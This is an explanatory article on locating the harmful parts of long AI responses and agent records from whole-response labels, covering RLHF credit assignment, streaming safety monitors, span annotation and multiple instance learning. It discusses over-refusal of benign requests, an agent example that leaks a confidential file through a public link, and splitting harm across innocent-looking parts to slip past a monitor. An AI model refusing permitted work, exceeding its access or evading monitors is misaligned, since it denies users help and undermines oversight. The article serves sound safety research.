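# Finding the harmful parts of a long AI response from labels on whole responses

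## What a label on a whole response leaves out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often respond to a question in many sentences. Companies and researchers who check these responses for harm usually give each one a single label, harmful or harmless, even though the harm may be in only one sentence. Localization is the task of finding which parts of a response account for its harmful label. Much of the research on localization tries to do this without asking people to mark the parts by hand.

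Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take paracetamol, a common painkiller that Americans know as acetaminophen, and gets this answer:

1. Paracetamol relieves mild to moderate pain and brings down a fever.
2. Most pharmacies sell it in tablets of 500 milligrams.
3. Many cold and flu remedies also contain it, so check their labels first.
4. The right dose for an adult is four tablets every two hours.
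5. See a doctor if the pain lasts longer than three days.
6. Keep the tablets out of the reach of children.

Five of these sentences are sound, but the fourth is dangerous. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4,000 milligrams a day, and a reader who followed the advice would reach it with the second dose. A safety rater who reads the answer records only the label "harmful", which applies to the whole answer, including the sound warning about children.

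A response-level label is one verdict or numerical reward for a complete response. A part is any piece of the response that could have its own score, whether a word, a longer span, a sentence or a step in an argument.

### How models learn from whole answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the answer, and repeats. Training changes these probabilities.

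A classifier takes a text and returns a score, such as an estimated probability that the text is harmful. Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting its internal numbers to bring its scores closer to the labels. They then choose a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms. Companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots to check what the chatbots write. A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores a response while the chatbot is still writing it and can stop the response partway.

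Developers also use labels to train the chatbot itself. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and its complete answer and returns a single number for quality. In the last step, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

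If r(chosen) is the reward model's score for the answer the rater preferred, and r(rejected) its score for the other, training minimizes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This quantity, the loss, falls as the gap between the two scores grows. It has no term for a sentence or a word. A rater who prefers a correct answer about paracetamol to the one above supplies only the fact that the correct answer is better. That the dose was the reason has to emerge from many other comparisons.

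Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the chatbot's probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so DPO subtracts the log-probability of every token in the rejected answer. The terms for any opening that the two answers share cancel out, but there is no such cancellation when the answers begin differently. Had the chosen answer been identical except for the dose, everything before the dose would have contributed equally to both sums, and training would have put no direct pressure on it.

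### Why raters judge the whole

Money is part of the reason labels usually cover whole responses. According to Lambert, one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment by a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Those prices are for judging complete answers, and labeling smaller parts takes more work. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with responses. Its harmful responses average about 21 sentences and 416 words, so a person labeling every word of a typical one would make about 416 decisions instead of one.

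Labels also need to be collected quickly, because feedback works best on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, and that model keeps changing. Lambert describes a typical contract under which a data vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and warns that data often becomes outdated if a team can't use it in training right away. Slower labeling makes this worse. He mentions token-level feedback as a less explored option that gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect.

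Even with unlimited money and time, raters would have a good reason to read to the end, because harm depends on context. "Four tablets every two hours" is dangerous advice about paracetamol but harmless advice about peppermints. Even the advice about paracetamol would be harmless if the sentence before had introduced it as a mistake that sends people to hospital. Automatic judges need context too. *SentGuard* (2026) points out that a check after every token often has to evaluate incomplete text, while a check at the end has the full context but comes too late to intervene. A label on the whole response is therefore often better informed than labels on its parts, as well as cheaper, but it doesn't show where the harm is.

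*NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates response moderation on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, both of which attach safety labels to whole model outputs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, identifies collecting token-level annotations as a main obstacle to training a monitor that works token by token. Qwen3Guard's developers instead used software to derive token labels from labels on whole samples.

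### Copying the label to every token

The simplest derivation is to copy. If the response is harmful, every token in it gets the label "harmful". Lambert describes this procedure for outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution to, say, a mathematics problem is correct: the verdict on the final answer goes onto every token of the solution. For a response of T tokens the loss is

−(1/T) Σ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

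where pₜ is the classifier's score at token t and y is the label of the whole response. Carried over to harm, with y = 1 for a harmful response, the second term vanishes, and the training pushes the score of every token toward 1.

The paracetamol answer has 65 words. If each word is one token, copying the response's label to every token marks all 65 as harmful, though 53 of them belong to sound sentences. Even in the fourth sentence, the words "The right dose for an adult is" could begin a correct answer. Li and colleagues count about a third of the words in harmful responses as harmful. They never label function words such as prepositions as harmful, because they observed that harmful intent is associated more with nouns, verbs and adjectives. Copying the label makes no such exception, so it marks "the" as harmful four times.

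When the same text appears with conflicting labels, a classifier minimizes its loss by giving that text a score equal to the proportion of the labels that are harmful. Suppose a simple classifier scores one word at a time, and 300 of the 1,000 responses in its training set are harmful. If "the" is equally common in harmful and harmless responses, its best score is 0.3, which is uninformative and does little damage. But suppose "paracetamol" appears in only ten responses, once in each, and eight of those are harmful. Its best score is then 0.8, so the classifier treats the name of a common painkiller as a sign of harm.

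Modern classifiers read each token together with the text before it, so they can score the same word differently in different contexts, but they can still mis-score a harmless opening sentence. If ten responses in the training set open with the same harmless sentence and one of them goes on to recommend a dangerous dose, the best score for that sentence's tokens is 0.1. This may be a useful forecast of how responses with that opening turn out, but it is wrong as a measure of harm in the sentence itself. Lambert notes the corresponding limit in mathematics, where an outcome reward model gives the probability, at each token, that the solution will end correctly, but its training does not capture errors in the reasoning along the way.

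Reinforcement learning also copies a single value to every token of a response. In Lambert's example, two answers receive rewards of 3 and 1. The algorithm subtracts the average, 2, and assigns +1 to every token of the better answer and −1 to every token of the worse one. If the paracetamol answer is the worse one, "See a doctor" receives the same penalty as "four tablets every two hours".

A reasonable defense of this practice is that the errors average out. Advice to see a doctor also appears in highly rated answers, where it receives +1, while a dangerous dose seldom appears in them. With enough samples, the undeserved penalties should shrink relative to the deserved ones. This works less well for harmless wording that occurs mostly in bad answers, which keeps receiving penalties however many samples there are.

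Developers can instead attach the label to the last token alone. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) explains that such labels are enough for classifying complete responses but don't directly train a classifier to spot harm as it emerges, so an accurate classifier can still be slow to react to harm in an unfinished response. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between response-level labels and token-level predictions, and lists several fixes, such as smoothing the scores or pooling them over a window of text. Multiple instance learning is a method for learning about the members of a group from a label on the group, without assuming that every member deserves the label.

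### What localization is for

The most urgent reason to locate the harmful part of a response is to stop the response in time. Li and colleagues describe two options for a service that checks only complete answers. It can show the text as the model writes it, but the user may then read the harmful part before the service withdraws it. Or it can hold the text until the check is done, which makes the user wait. A streaming monitor avoids both problems if it reacts at the right moment. In the paracetamol answer, that moment comes somewhere in the fourth sentence, and the monitor has to recognize it before seeing the fifth and sixth.

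A service that edits responses can check the complete response before deciding which part is wrong, which a streaming monitor cannot do. If the fourth sentence is identified as the wrong one, the service can replace it with a correct one (one or two tablets, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in a day) and keep the rest. With only a label on the whole response, it can only discard the answer. Li and colleagues mention refusing directly, generating a new response and switching to another model as possible reactions to a flagged response, and each of these discards five good sentences along with the bad one.

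The remaining use is to focus training on the harmful part of a response. Li and colleagues try this with a token-level form of DPO, which multiplies the contribution of each token in the rejected answer by a harm score from their monitor. A token with a score near zero contributes almost nothing, while "four tablets every two hours" would keep its full weight if the monitor scored it correctly. The benefit depends on accurate scores, because training would focus on the wrong sentence if the monitor gave that sentence its high scores.

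### Overblocking, over-refusal and the suspected cause

Overblocking occurs when a monitor stops a harmless response from the chatbot because its classifier scored the response above the threshold. Developers can reduce overblocking by accepting more missed harm, and Li and colleagues expect them to choose differently in different settings: a filter on children's content should miss as little harm as possible, while developers of a customer-service tool may accept some misses to avoid interrupting users.

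Over-refusal is an error by the chatbot itself, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the denial of a query that sounds harmful but is benign. The standard example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also uses, is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Lambert quotes a model that responded to a similar question by refusing to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". He adds that such refusals have become less prominent since 2023. Researchers still measure them with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as collections of harmless prompts in superficially risky language.

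Overblocking and over-refusal need different remedies. A developer can reduce overblocking by raising the monitor's threshold or replacing the monitor, without changing the chatbot. Over-refusal usually comes from the chatbot's own training, and no change to an external monitor will make the chatbot answer. Together they make up collateral refusals, the harmless uses lost to a safety measure.

Copying a response's label onto every sentence in it is a plausible reason why monitors block harmless answers and chatbots avoid harmless topics. A monitor that learned to associate "paracetamol" with harm would block sound answers about paracetamol. A chatbot trained with a penalty on every sentence of a bad answer about the drug might become reluctant to discuss doses at all. If so, a system that located the harmful sentences could catch as much harm while blocking fewer harmless uses.

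Research on prompts gives the idea some support. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learn to link the harmless wording in those requests to refusal, as well as the harmful wording, and then refuse benign requests that share it. This is the same kind of mistake as blaming the word "paracetamol" for the dose. But their training examples include no harmful responses whose labels could be copied to their parts, so over-refusal can evidently arise in another way.

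Lambert also cautions against blaming the training method alone. He points to the guidelines teams use to select data, the standing instructions given to a deployed model, and the separate filters around it. The choice of threshold also matters, because any monitor blocks fewer harmless responses if its operators let more harm through. A fair test of the hypothesis has to hold the amount of harm caught constant and change only whether the training labels are copied or localized.

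## What it means for one part of a response to be the harmful part

Most readers of the paracetamol answer would call its fourth sentence the harmful part. They could mean that the sentence is dangerous advice, that the answer becomes dangerous there, that a dangerous answer was likely from there on, or that the answer would be safe without it. These are four different quantities, and a method that estimates one of them can be wrong about another.

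### Four quantities

Let x be the user's question and y the response, with parts y₁ to yₙ in order. Let H(x, y) be 1 if a careful rater would judge y harmful as an answer to x, and 0 otherwise.

A part is harmful in itself if a rater who sees only that part, and is told what its words refer to, judges it harmful. The rater needs to be told because the fourth sentence, "The right dose for an adult is four tablets every two hours", doesn't name the drug, and without the name the rater wouldn't judge it harmful. Once the rater knows that these are 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol, the fourth sentence is the only one of the six that is harmful in itself.

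The onset is the first point at which the text so far is harmful, or the smallest t for which H(x, y₁…yₜ) = 1. It is the fourth sentence if t counts sentences, and "hours", the last word of that sentence, if t counts words. The onset is not earlier because "four tablets every two" could still continue with "days", which would keep the reader far below the daily limit. A person highlighting the harmful words would probably begin four words earlier, at "four".

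Future risk is the expected harmfulness of the completed response, given only its beginning:

Rₜ = E[H(x, Y) | x, y₁…yₜ],

where Y is the complete response that the chatbot goes on to write. It depends on the chatbot as well as the text, since one chatbot may finish the same beginning safely more often than another. A developer can estimate it by letting the chatbot finish the same beginning many times. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a streaming monitor called StreamGuard, contrasts this kind of forecasting with "boundary detection", the search for the earliest point at which a response has become unsafe. Its monitor learns to forecast without exact labels for that point.

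The contribution of a part is the change in the verdict when the part is taken out or replaced:

Cᵢ = H(x, y) − H(x, y without yᵢ).

The table gives all four for the paracetamol answer. The future risks are invented values for a hypothetical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in about three out of a hundred answers and occasionally corrects itself.

| Sentence | Harmful in itself | Text so far harmful | Future risk after it | Contribution |
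|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pain and fever | no | no | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2. Tablet strength | no | no | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3. Cold remedies | no | no | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4. Dose | yes | yes (onset) | 0.96 | 1 |
| 5. See a doctor | no | yes | 0.98 | 0 |
| 6. Children | no | yes | 1 | 0 |

The columns differ after the fourth sentence. The advice to see a doctor is sound, but the text that ends with it is harmful because it still includes the dose. The same distinction applies to the training data for *SentGuard*, which consists of conversations cut off after each sentence, with safety annotations for each shortened text. A "harmful" label on such a text doesn't necessarily mean that its newest sentence is harmful.

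Even in the fourth sentence, harm is harder to assign to individual words than the table suggests. Replacing "four" with "one" gives one tablet every two hours, or 6,000 milligrams over a full day, which is still above the limit of 4,000. Replacing "two" with "six" gives four tablets every six hours, or 8,000 milligrams. Neither change alone makes the answer safe, so by this measure neither number contributes to the harm, even though changing both would solve the problem. A person marking the harmful words would surely mark both numbers.

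### Where the definitions fail

Suppose a history lesson quotes the slur on an old poster and explains why it was vile. The lesson is harmless, but the first definition wrongly flags the slur because the word is harmful in itself. The contribution definition correctly doesn't flag it, because removing the word would not change the verdict on the lesson. The onset definition flags nothing if the lesson introduces the quotation before giving it, but it may flag a sentence that opens with the slur, since the text may look like abuse until the next few words.

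Suppose a response warns against secretly tracking a partner's phone and then explains how to do it. The warning is true, and removing it would not make the response safer. But if the chatbot often follows such warnings with instructions, future risk rises at the warning. That is a correct forecast, but the harm itself is in the instructions, which is where the onset falls. A training method that penalized the parts with high future risk would teach the chatbot to stop giving warnings.

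Some harm can't be traced to a single part of a response. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes an AI system that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step can look routine and none is harmful in itself, but together they expose a confidential document. The harm begins with the link, although the earlier steps may have been just as necessary. If the leak needed all three steps, deleting any one would have prevented it, so each has a contribution of 1 and the total is three times the actual harm. The opposite error occurs when a response gives the same dangerous dose twice. Deleting either statement leaves the other, so each has a contribution of zero. Any formula for dividing a response's reward among its parts has to deal with both cases. People can also deliberately spread harm over several innocent-looking parts to get it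 past a monitor.

"Yes, that's safe" is a good answer to someone who asks about taking two tablets with water and a harmful one to someone who asks about taking twenty. The first definition fails in this case even if the rater sees the entire response, because the number of tablets appears only in the question. The other three definitions can handle the case because they include the question x, but a classifier that receives only the response can't distinguish the safe answer from the harmful one.

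The onset can fail to explain the label when a response later corrects itself. If the paracetamol answer ended by retracting the dose and giving the right one, many raters would call the complete answer harmless. The text up to "hours" would still be harmful, so a response labelled harmless would have an onset. The onset may still be the right thing to look for in a service that shows text as the chatbot writes it, since a user could stop reading before the correction. Contribution gives the correction −1 and the wrong dose zero, which describes the finished text well but ignores what the user read before the correction.

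### How people mark harmful words

The best-known attempt to have people mark the harmful parts of a text used online comments and predates today's chatbots. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the "toxic spans" in posts, where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that can drive people out of a conversation. The posts came from Civil Comments, a commenting service that closed in 2017, and a majority of at least three raters had already judged each one toxic.

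New raters then had to identify which parts of these posts were responsible for the verdict by highlighting every toxic sequence of words, of any length. If they thought that the post wasn't toxic after all, or that the whole post should be marked, they ticked a box and highlighted nothing, so an empty annotation could mean either.

The organizers counted a character as toxic if most of a post's raters had highlighted it. The resulting spans are short, averaging 13 characters in the training set and 8 in the test set, in posts of roughly 200 characters. Most spans in the training set are single words, and the most common include "stupid" and "idiot". Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), one of the competing teams, report in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* that the longest span was 176 words long. They also found obvious mistakes. In a post about "liars" and "thugs", for example, the marked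 span was "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing".

Although every post in the data had a toxic label, some have no toxic span. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) report in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* that this is true of 6.1% of posts in the training set and 19.7% in the test set. They suggest that the raters may have disagreed about which words were toxic, or may have agreed that no particular words made the post toxic. Under the majority rule, disagreement could leave a post without a span. For example, one such post reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." If one rater highlighted "despicable", another "piece of trash", and a third ticked the box for the whole post, no word would have a majority.

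Raters agreed moderately well. On an initial sample of 35 posts, Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa stayed above 0.55 on larger samples of up to 1,000 posts. The researchers considered this reasonably high for such a subjective task.

The best competing system scored 70.83% on F1, which combines the share of toxic characters a system found with the share of the characters it marked that were toxic. On a post without a toxic span, a system scored 100% if it marked nothing and zero otherwise, so a system that marked something in every post would have lost almost 20 points on the test set from those posts alone. A simple list of words that were often toxic in the training data scored 64.98%, less than six points behind the winner. The word list's success suggests that the raters mostly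 marked words that are insulting in themselves, even though they had been asked what was responsible for the verdict, which sounds like a question about contribution.

A system trained on one set of annotations can do badly on another. Schouten and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the competition's posts and tested it on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab whose annotators highlighted the words that could justify their verdict. It scored 42.7%, while the same model trained on HateXplain scored 74.9%. Part of the gap must come from differences in vocabulary between the platforms, but the two groups of annotators may also have had different ideas of what to mark.

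Clear rules and a narrow subject seem to help raters agree. In *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), Sarker, Sultana and colleagues had two raters use a shared rulebook to mark toxic spans in comments on software code. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, but they disagreed at least partly on 928 of 3,757 comments, or about one in four. The comments average about 23 words and symbols, so two raters can disagree about one word in a comment and agree on the rest.

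Longer AI responses are a harder test, and the available human labels avoid some of the difficulty. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the explicitly risky tokens in 300 responses chosen because their unsafe spans were easy to locate, and the first marked token was treated as the onset of harm. Two monitors trained with token-level labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop responses before the onset, which *NExT-Guard* attributes to overreaction to keywords. These early stops are errors if the goal is to detect the onset, but some may be justified if the goal is to forecast harm. We can't tell which from the marked tokens, because they don't show how often responses that begin this way become harmful.

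### Marking steps in the records of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending emails. Its record is a series of steps. An annotator can easily tell where each step begins and ends, but has more difficulty deciding which one is harmful.

Lin and colleagues look for the first hazard step, the earliest step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if the agent carried it out. In their file-sharing example, this is the step that creates the public link. It corresponds to the onset, but for actions instead of sentences. Their monitor, DreamGuard, also learns a second score for the steps leading up to the hazard. The training target is 1 for the step just before the hazard step, falls exponentially for earlier steps, and is zero beyond a fixed number of steps. A routine file search therefore gets a positive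 target in some records that end in a leak and a target of zero in every record that ends safely. A model trained on both will learn a score between the two. That score resembles future risk, but it depends on the chosen decay rate as well as on how often harm follows.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points instead of one. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the rules, and the last preventable step is the last point where stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Suppose the agent in the file-sharing example emails the public link to a customer. Moving the file might be the signal if nothing in the task called for it, creating the link would be the boundary, and sending the email could be the last preventable step. The paper's monitor should let the agent continue before the signal, ask for clarification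 between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent at the boundary or any later step.

The labeling instructions count only the agent's own actions, not risky requests from the user. Harmless information gathering does not cross the boundary just because the agent later does something unsafe. An attempt at an irreversible action counts as harm even if it fails, and a correction cannot undo that harm as it could in a written answer.

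GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, proposed the labels from each complete record. A second model checked them using only the steps up to the one in question, which guards against labels that depend on hindsight. Gu and colleagues also ranked 14 monitors by how many unsafe records each flagged at all, and by how many it flagged no later than the labeled harm. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that the labels do not place the harm too early, because if they did, monitors that flagged the harm in time would have been counted as late. The comparison would not reveal labels that place the harm too late.

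Preparatory steps are the hardest to classify. In *Agent MechSuits*, a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that creates an empty script and only later fills it with harmful code. They point out that calling every step of a malicious task harmful confuses the task's purpose with each action's effect, while calling the preparation harmless understates its risk. They labeled only the critical steps that carry out the attack as harmful. Their detector, a probe that reads the agent's internal activations, averaged 97% accuracy. But the only steps from malicious tasks in this test were critical steps and refusals, so the result is little evidence of how well the probe classifies ambiguous preparatory steps.

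Whether an early stop counts as a success or a failure depends on which step it is measured against. Lin and colleagues count it as a success when a monitor intervenes before the first hazard step. DreamGuard did so in 96.3% of unsafe records on SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, by an average of 3.63 steps. Gu and colleagues class a stop as early if it comes two or more steps before the last preventable one, and warn that it may block harmless work. To train against early stops, they built 512 pairs of records that are identical up to the point where one breaks the rules and the other does not. Any alarm on the shared steps would also stop the harmless version. Stopping early makes sense only where the steps before the harm usually lead to it. That seems to be the case on SafetyDrift, where DreamGuard raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe records.

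Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, measured how well people agree about agent records and how well they find the risky steps. A model inserted mistakes into some of 1,147 candidate records, most of them artificial, and three annotators then independently accepted or rejected each record. Pairs of annotators agreed 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.54. These figures measure agreement on whole records, not on which step was risky. Wang and colleagues then kept only the records that all three annotators had accepted.

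Three other people, trained alongside the annotators, located the risky steps in the remaining artificial records with an F1 of 89.6%. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 59%. The human score is encouraging, but these records had already passed a unanimous vote, and an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. The records average 24 steps, so that window covers more than a quarter of a typical record.

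Knowing how a record ends also seems to help in judging whether it is safe or unsafe. When Wang and colleagues cut off the unsafe records right after the first risky action, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average F1 on this task fell from 80% to 64%, though the mix of records also changed. An annotator who has read to the end may therefore mark a step as risky even when the text up to that step gives a monitor little reason to stop there.

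## Multiple instance learning: token scores from response labels

A developer who has only response-level labels can still train a classifier to score every part of a response. The classifier scores the parts, a rule combines their scores into one score for the response, and training adjusts the classifier to move that score closer to the response's label. This method is called multiple instance learning (MIL), a name that comes from research on drug design.

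### Keys, molecules and sentences

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, explain the problem with a story about a locksmith. Everyone on an office's staff has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith has to work out what shape of key opens the door, but the staff hand over whole chains without pointing out the right key, and the locksmith can't try the keys in the lock.

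Their actual subject was molecules, which can twist into many shapes. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds to a target without learning which shape did the binding. Later papers call the molecule a bag and each of its shapes an instance. The idea is a little older. *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, by Viola, Platt and Zhang, traces it to 1990 work on reading handwritten digits in ZIP codes, where the software had to find each digit as well as recognize it.

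The standard assumption of MIL is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. If yᵢ is the hidden label of instance i (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and Y is the label of the bag, then

Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ).

Dietterich and colleagues tested three kinds of algorithm on molecules that people had smelled and classified as musky or not. An algorithm that treated every shape a musky molecule could take as musky did very poorly. The best one searched for a range of shapes that included at least one shape of every musky molecule and no shape of any other molecule, and it classified 89% of molecules correctly. That figure may be too high, since its settings were chosen to do well on the test data, as Maron and Lozano-Perez note in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*. The first algorithm's failure is a warning for AI safety, because copying a response's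 harmful label to all its tokens makes the same mistake.

When MIL is applied to chatbots, the response is the bag, its tokens or sentences are the instances, and "harmful" is the positive label. The paracetamol answer fits the assumption because its fourth sentence is harmful and so is the whole answer. The leaked document does not fit if the instances are single steps, because none of the three steps was harmful on its own. Some MIL models can also violate the assumption even when the data fit it.

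The original formulation treats the instances in a bag as unordered and independent of each other, but the meaning of text depends on word order and context. "Two tablets every four hours" has the same words as "four tablets every two hours" and is much closer to correct advice, so a classifier that scored each word in isolation would miss the difference. Text classifiers therefore use some of the surrounding context to score each token.

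What the scores mean depends on how much of the response the classifier reads. A classifier that sees one sentence at a time can at best estimate whether that sentence is harmful in itself. One that reads everything up to the current token may give a harmless sentence like "See a doctor" a high score because the text before it is harmful. Both sets of scores match the response's label, so the label alone is no reason to prefer either.

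### Why harmless labels say more

If the standard assumption holds, every part of a response labeled harmless is harmless. A harmful label gives much less information about the parts. For a response with six sentences, it rules out only one of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of sentence labels, the one in which all six are harmless. Maron and Lozano-Perez point out that the ratio of negative to positive instances in a positive bag can be arbitrarily high, which makes MIL harder than ordinary learning from labels with some errors.

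The classifier can still learn by comparing responses. Suppose the training set includes harmless answers that mention the strength of the tablets, the cold remedies, and the advice to keep them away from children. Training on those answers lowers the scores of such sentences. To give the dangerous answer a high score, the classifier has to raise the score of something the harmless answers don't contain, which is most likely the dose.

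Maron and Lozano-Perez turned this reasoning into an algorithm that looks for a point close to at least one instance from every positive bag and far from all instances in negative bags. They tested it on five positive and five negative artificial bags, each with 50 random points in a 100-by-100 square. A bag was positive if any of its points fell in a 5-by-5 square in the middle, which covers 0.25% of the area. The algorithm found the small square. Its score also had lower peaks where points from different positive bags happened to cluster, and the researchers acknowledge that with worse luck one of those peaks might have been the highest. More bags make such coincidences rarer but, as with copied labels, more data doesn't correct high scores for harmless wording that occurs mostly alongside harm.

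### Combining the scores

The classifier estimates the probability pᵢ that each part i of a response is harmful, and a pooling rule computes the response's score P from these estimates. For example, a harmful response might have four parts, scored 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Pooling rule | Formula | P in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Max | P = max pᵢ | 0.9 |
| Mean | P = (1/n) Σ pᵢ | 0.325 |
| Top-k | mean of the k highest pᵢ | 0.55 for k = 2 |
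| Noisy-or | P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | 0.935 |
| Attention | P = Σ aᵢpᵢ | 0.67 for weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Linear softmax | P = Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ | 0.669 |

Max pooling directly implements the standard assumption that a response is harmful exactly when at least one part is. Mean pooling contradicts it, because a response with one part that is almost certainly harmful can still pass with a threshold of 0.5. The mean falls further as harmless parts are added. If one of 21 sentences scores 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.048. Top-k pooling is a compromise that averages the k highest scores and assumes about k parts are harmful.

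Noisy-or gives the probability that at least one part is harmful, assuming the parts are independent. It exceeds 0.9 in the example because the three low scores raise the probability slightly.

In attention pooling, a small network computes the weights aᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced a widely used version for medical images, in which the weight of part i is

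aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ), with eᵢ = w · tanh(Vhᵢ).

Here hᵢ is a list of numbers that represents the part, and training sets w and V. Their version averages the representations hᵢ instead of the scores pᵢ, which affects localization. Linear softmax also takes a weighted average, but it weights each part's score by the score itself, so there is no second network to train.

### Which parts training pushes up

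The pooling rule also decides which parts take the blame for a harmful label. Suppose the classifier computes a number sᵢ for each part, its logit, and turns it into a probability with pᵢ = σ(sᵢ). When the response is harmful, training tries to raise log P. The upward push on part i is the derivative

∂log P / ∂sᵢ = (1/P) · (∂P/∂pᵢ) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

For noisy-or, 1 − P is the product of all the (1 − pⱼ), so ∂P/∂pᵢ is that product without part i, or (1 − P)/(1 − pᵢ). The factor (1 − pᵢ) cancels and leaves

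∂log P / ∂sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − P)/P.

Viola and colleagues give the same result. In the example, the push on each part is as follows (a negative number means that training lowers the part's score, and the attention weights are held fixed):

| Pooling rule | Part at 0.9 | Part at 0.2 | Each part at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.069 | 0.123 | 0.069 |
| Top-2 | 0.082 | 0.145 | 0 |
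| Noisy-or | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Attention | 0.094 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Linear softmax | 0.117 | −0.050 | −0.049 |

Mean pooling pushes up the scores of the parts at 0.1 exactly as hard as the score of the part at 0.9, which is nearly as indiscriminate as copying the label to every part. Noisy-or pushes each score in proportion to its current value, so most of the push goes to the highest-scoring part. Max pooling pushes only the highest-scoring part, so it can overlook a second harmful part. If the highest-scoring part is actually harmless, each further update on that response reinforces the mistake until a harmless response with similar wording corrects it.

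Linear softmax is the only rule here that lowers some scores in a harmful response. It raises scores above P/2, which is 0.335 in the example, and lowers the rest. This tends to drive scores toward 0 or 1, which makes it easier to tell which sentence to remove.

When the response is harmless, training raises log(1 − P) instead. Under noisy-or, this is the sum of all the log(1 − pᵢ), and the derivative for part i is −pᵢ, regardless of the other parts' scores. The standard assumption implies that every part of a harmless response is harmless, and training proceeds as if someone had labeled each part that way. Max pooling uses less of this information because each update lowers only the highest score.

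Attention pooling can leave high scores on parts of harmless responses. The classifier can lower a harmless response's overall score P by lowering the score of a suspicious part. It can also move attention weight away from that part without changing its score, which reduces P whenever the part scores above P. A harmless response can therefore have a low P and still contain a sentence that scores 0.9. This doesn't matter if a monitor uses only P, but it causes a false alarm if the monitor uses the score of each sentence.

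### Evidence from sound recordings

The clearest tests of pooling rules come from audio, where researchers have recordings labeled with the exact times of each sound. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained classifiers on ten-second clips labeled only with the sounds in them, such as a train horn. They then tested whether the classifiers could also detect when each sound occurred.

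The two rules identified the sounds in a clip about equally well, with an F1 of 50.1% for max pooling and 49.6% for noisy-or. Noisy-or was worse at timing them. Its scores for individual moments were so small that ordinary thresholds would almost certainly reject them. Even when the researchers used the test data to choose the best possible thresholds for both rules, noisy-or reached 40.9%, against 45.8% for max pooling. In a harder experiment on speech, the classifiers were trained only on which speech sounds each recording contained, and then had to transcribe new recordings. Max pooling got 41% of the sounds wrong, and noisy-or got 92% wrong.

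The cause is the length of the bag. In one recording, noisy-or gave a speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 short time steps. No single step looked positive, but the recording as a whole did, because 1 − 0.98¹³⁰ is 0.93. With P that high, the push pᵢ(1 − P)/P nearly vanishes, and the classifier stops learning to locate the sound. Likewise, if every word in a 400-word chatbot response scores 0.01, noisy-or gives the response 0.98. To keep a harmless response that long below 0.1, the average word has to score less than about 0.00026.

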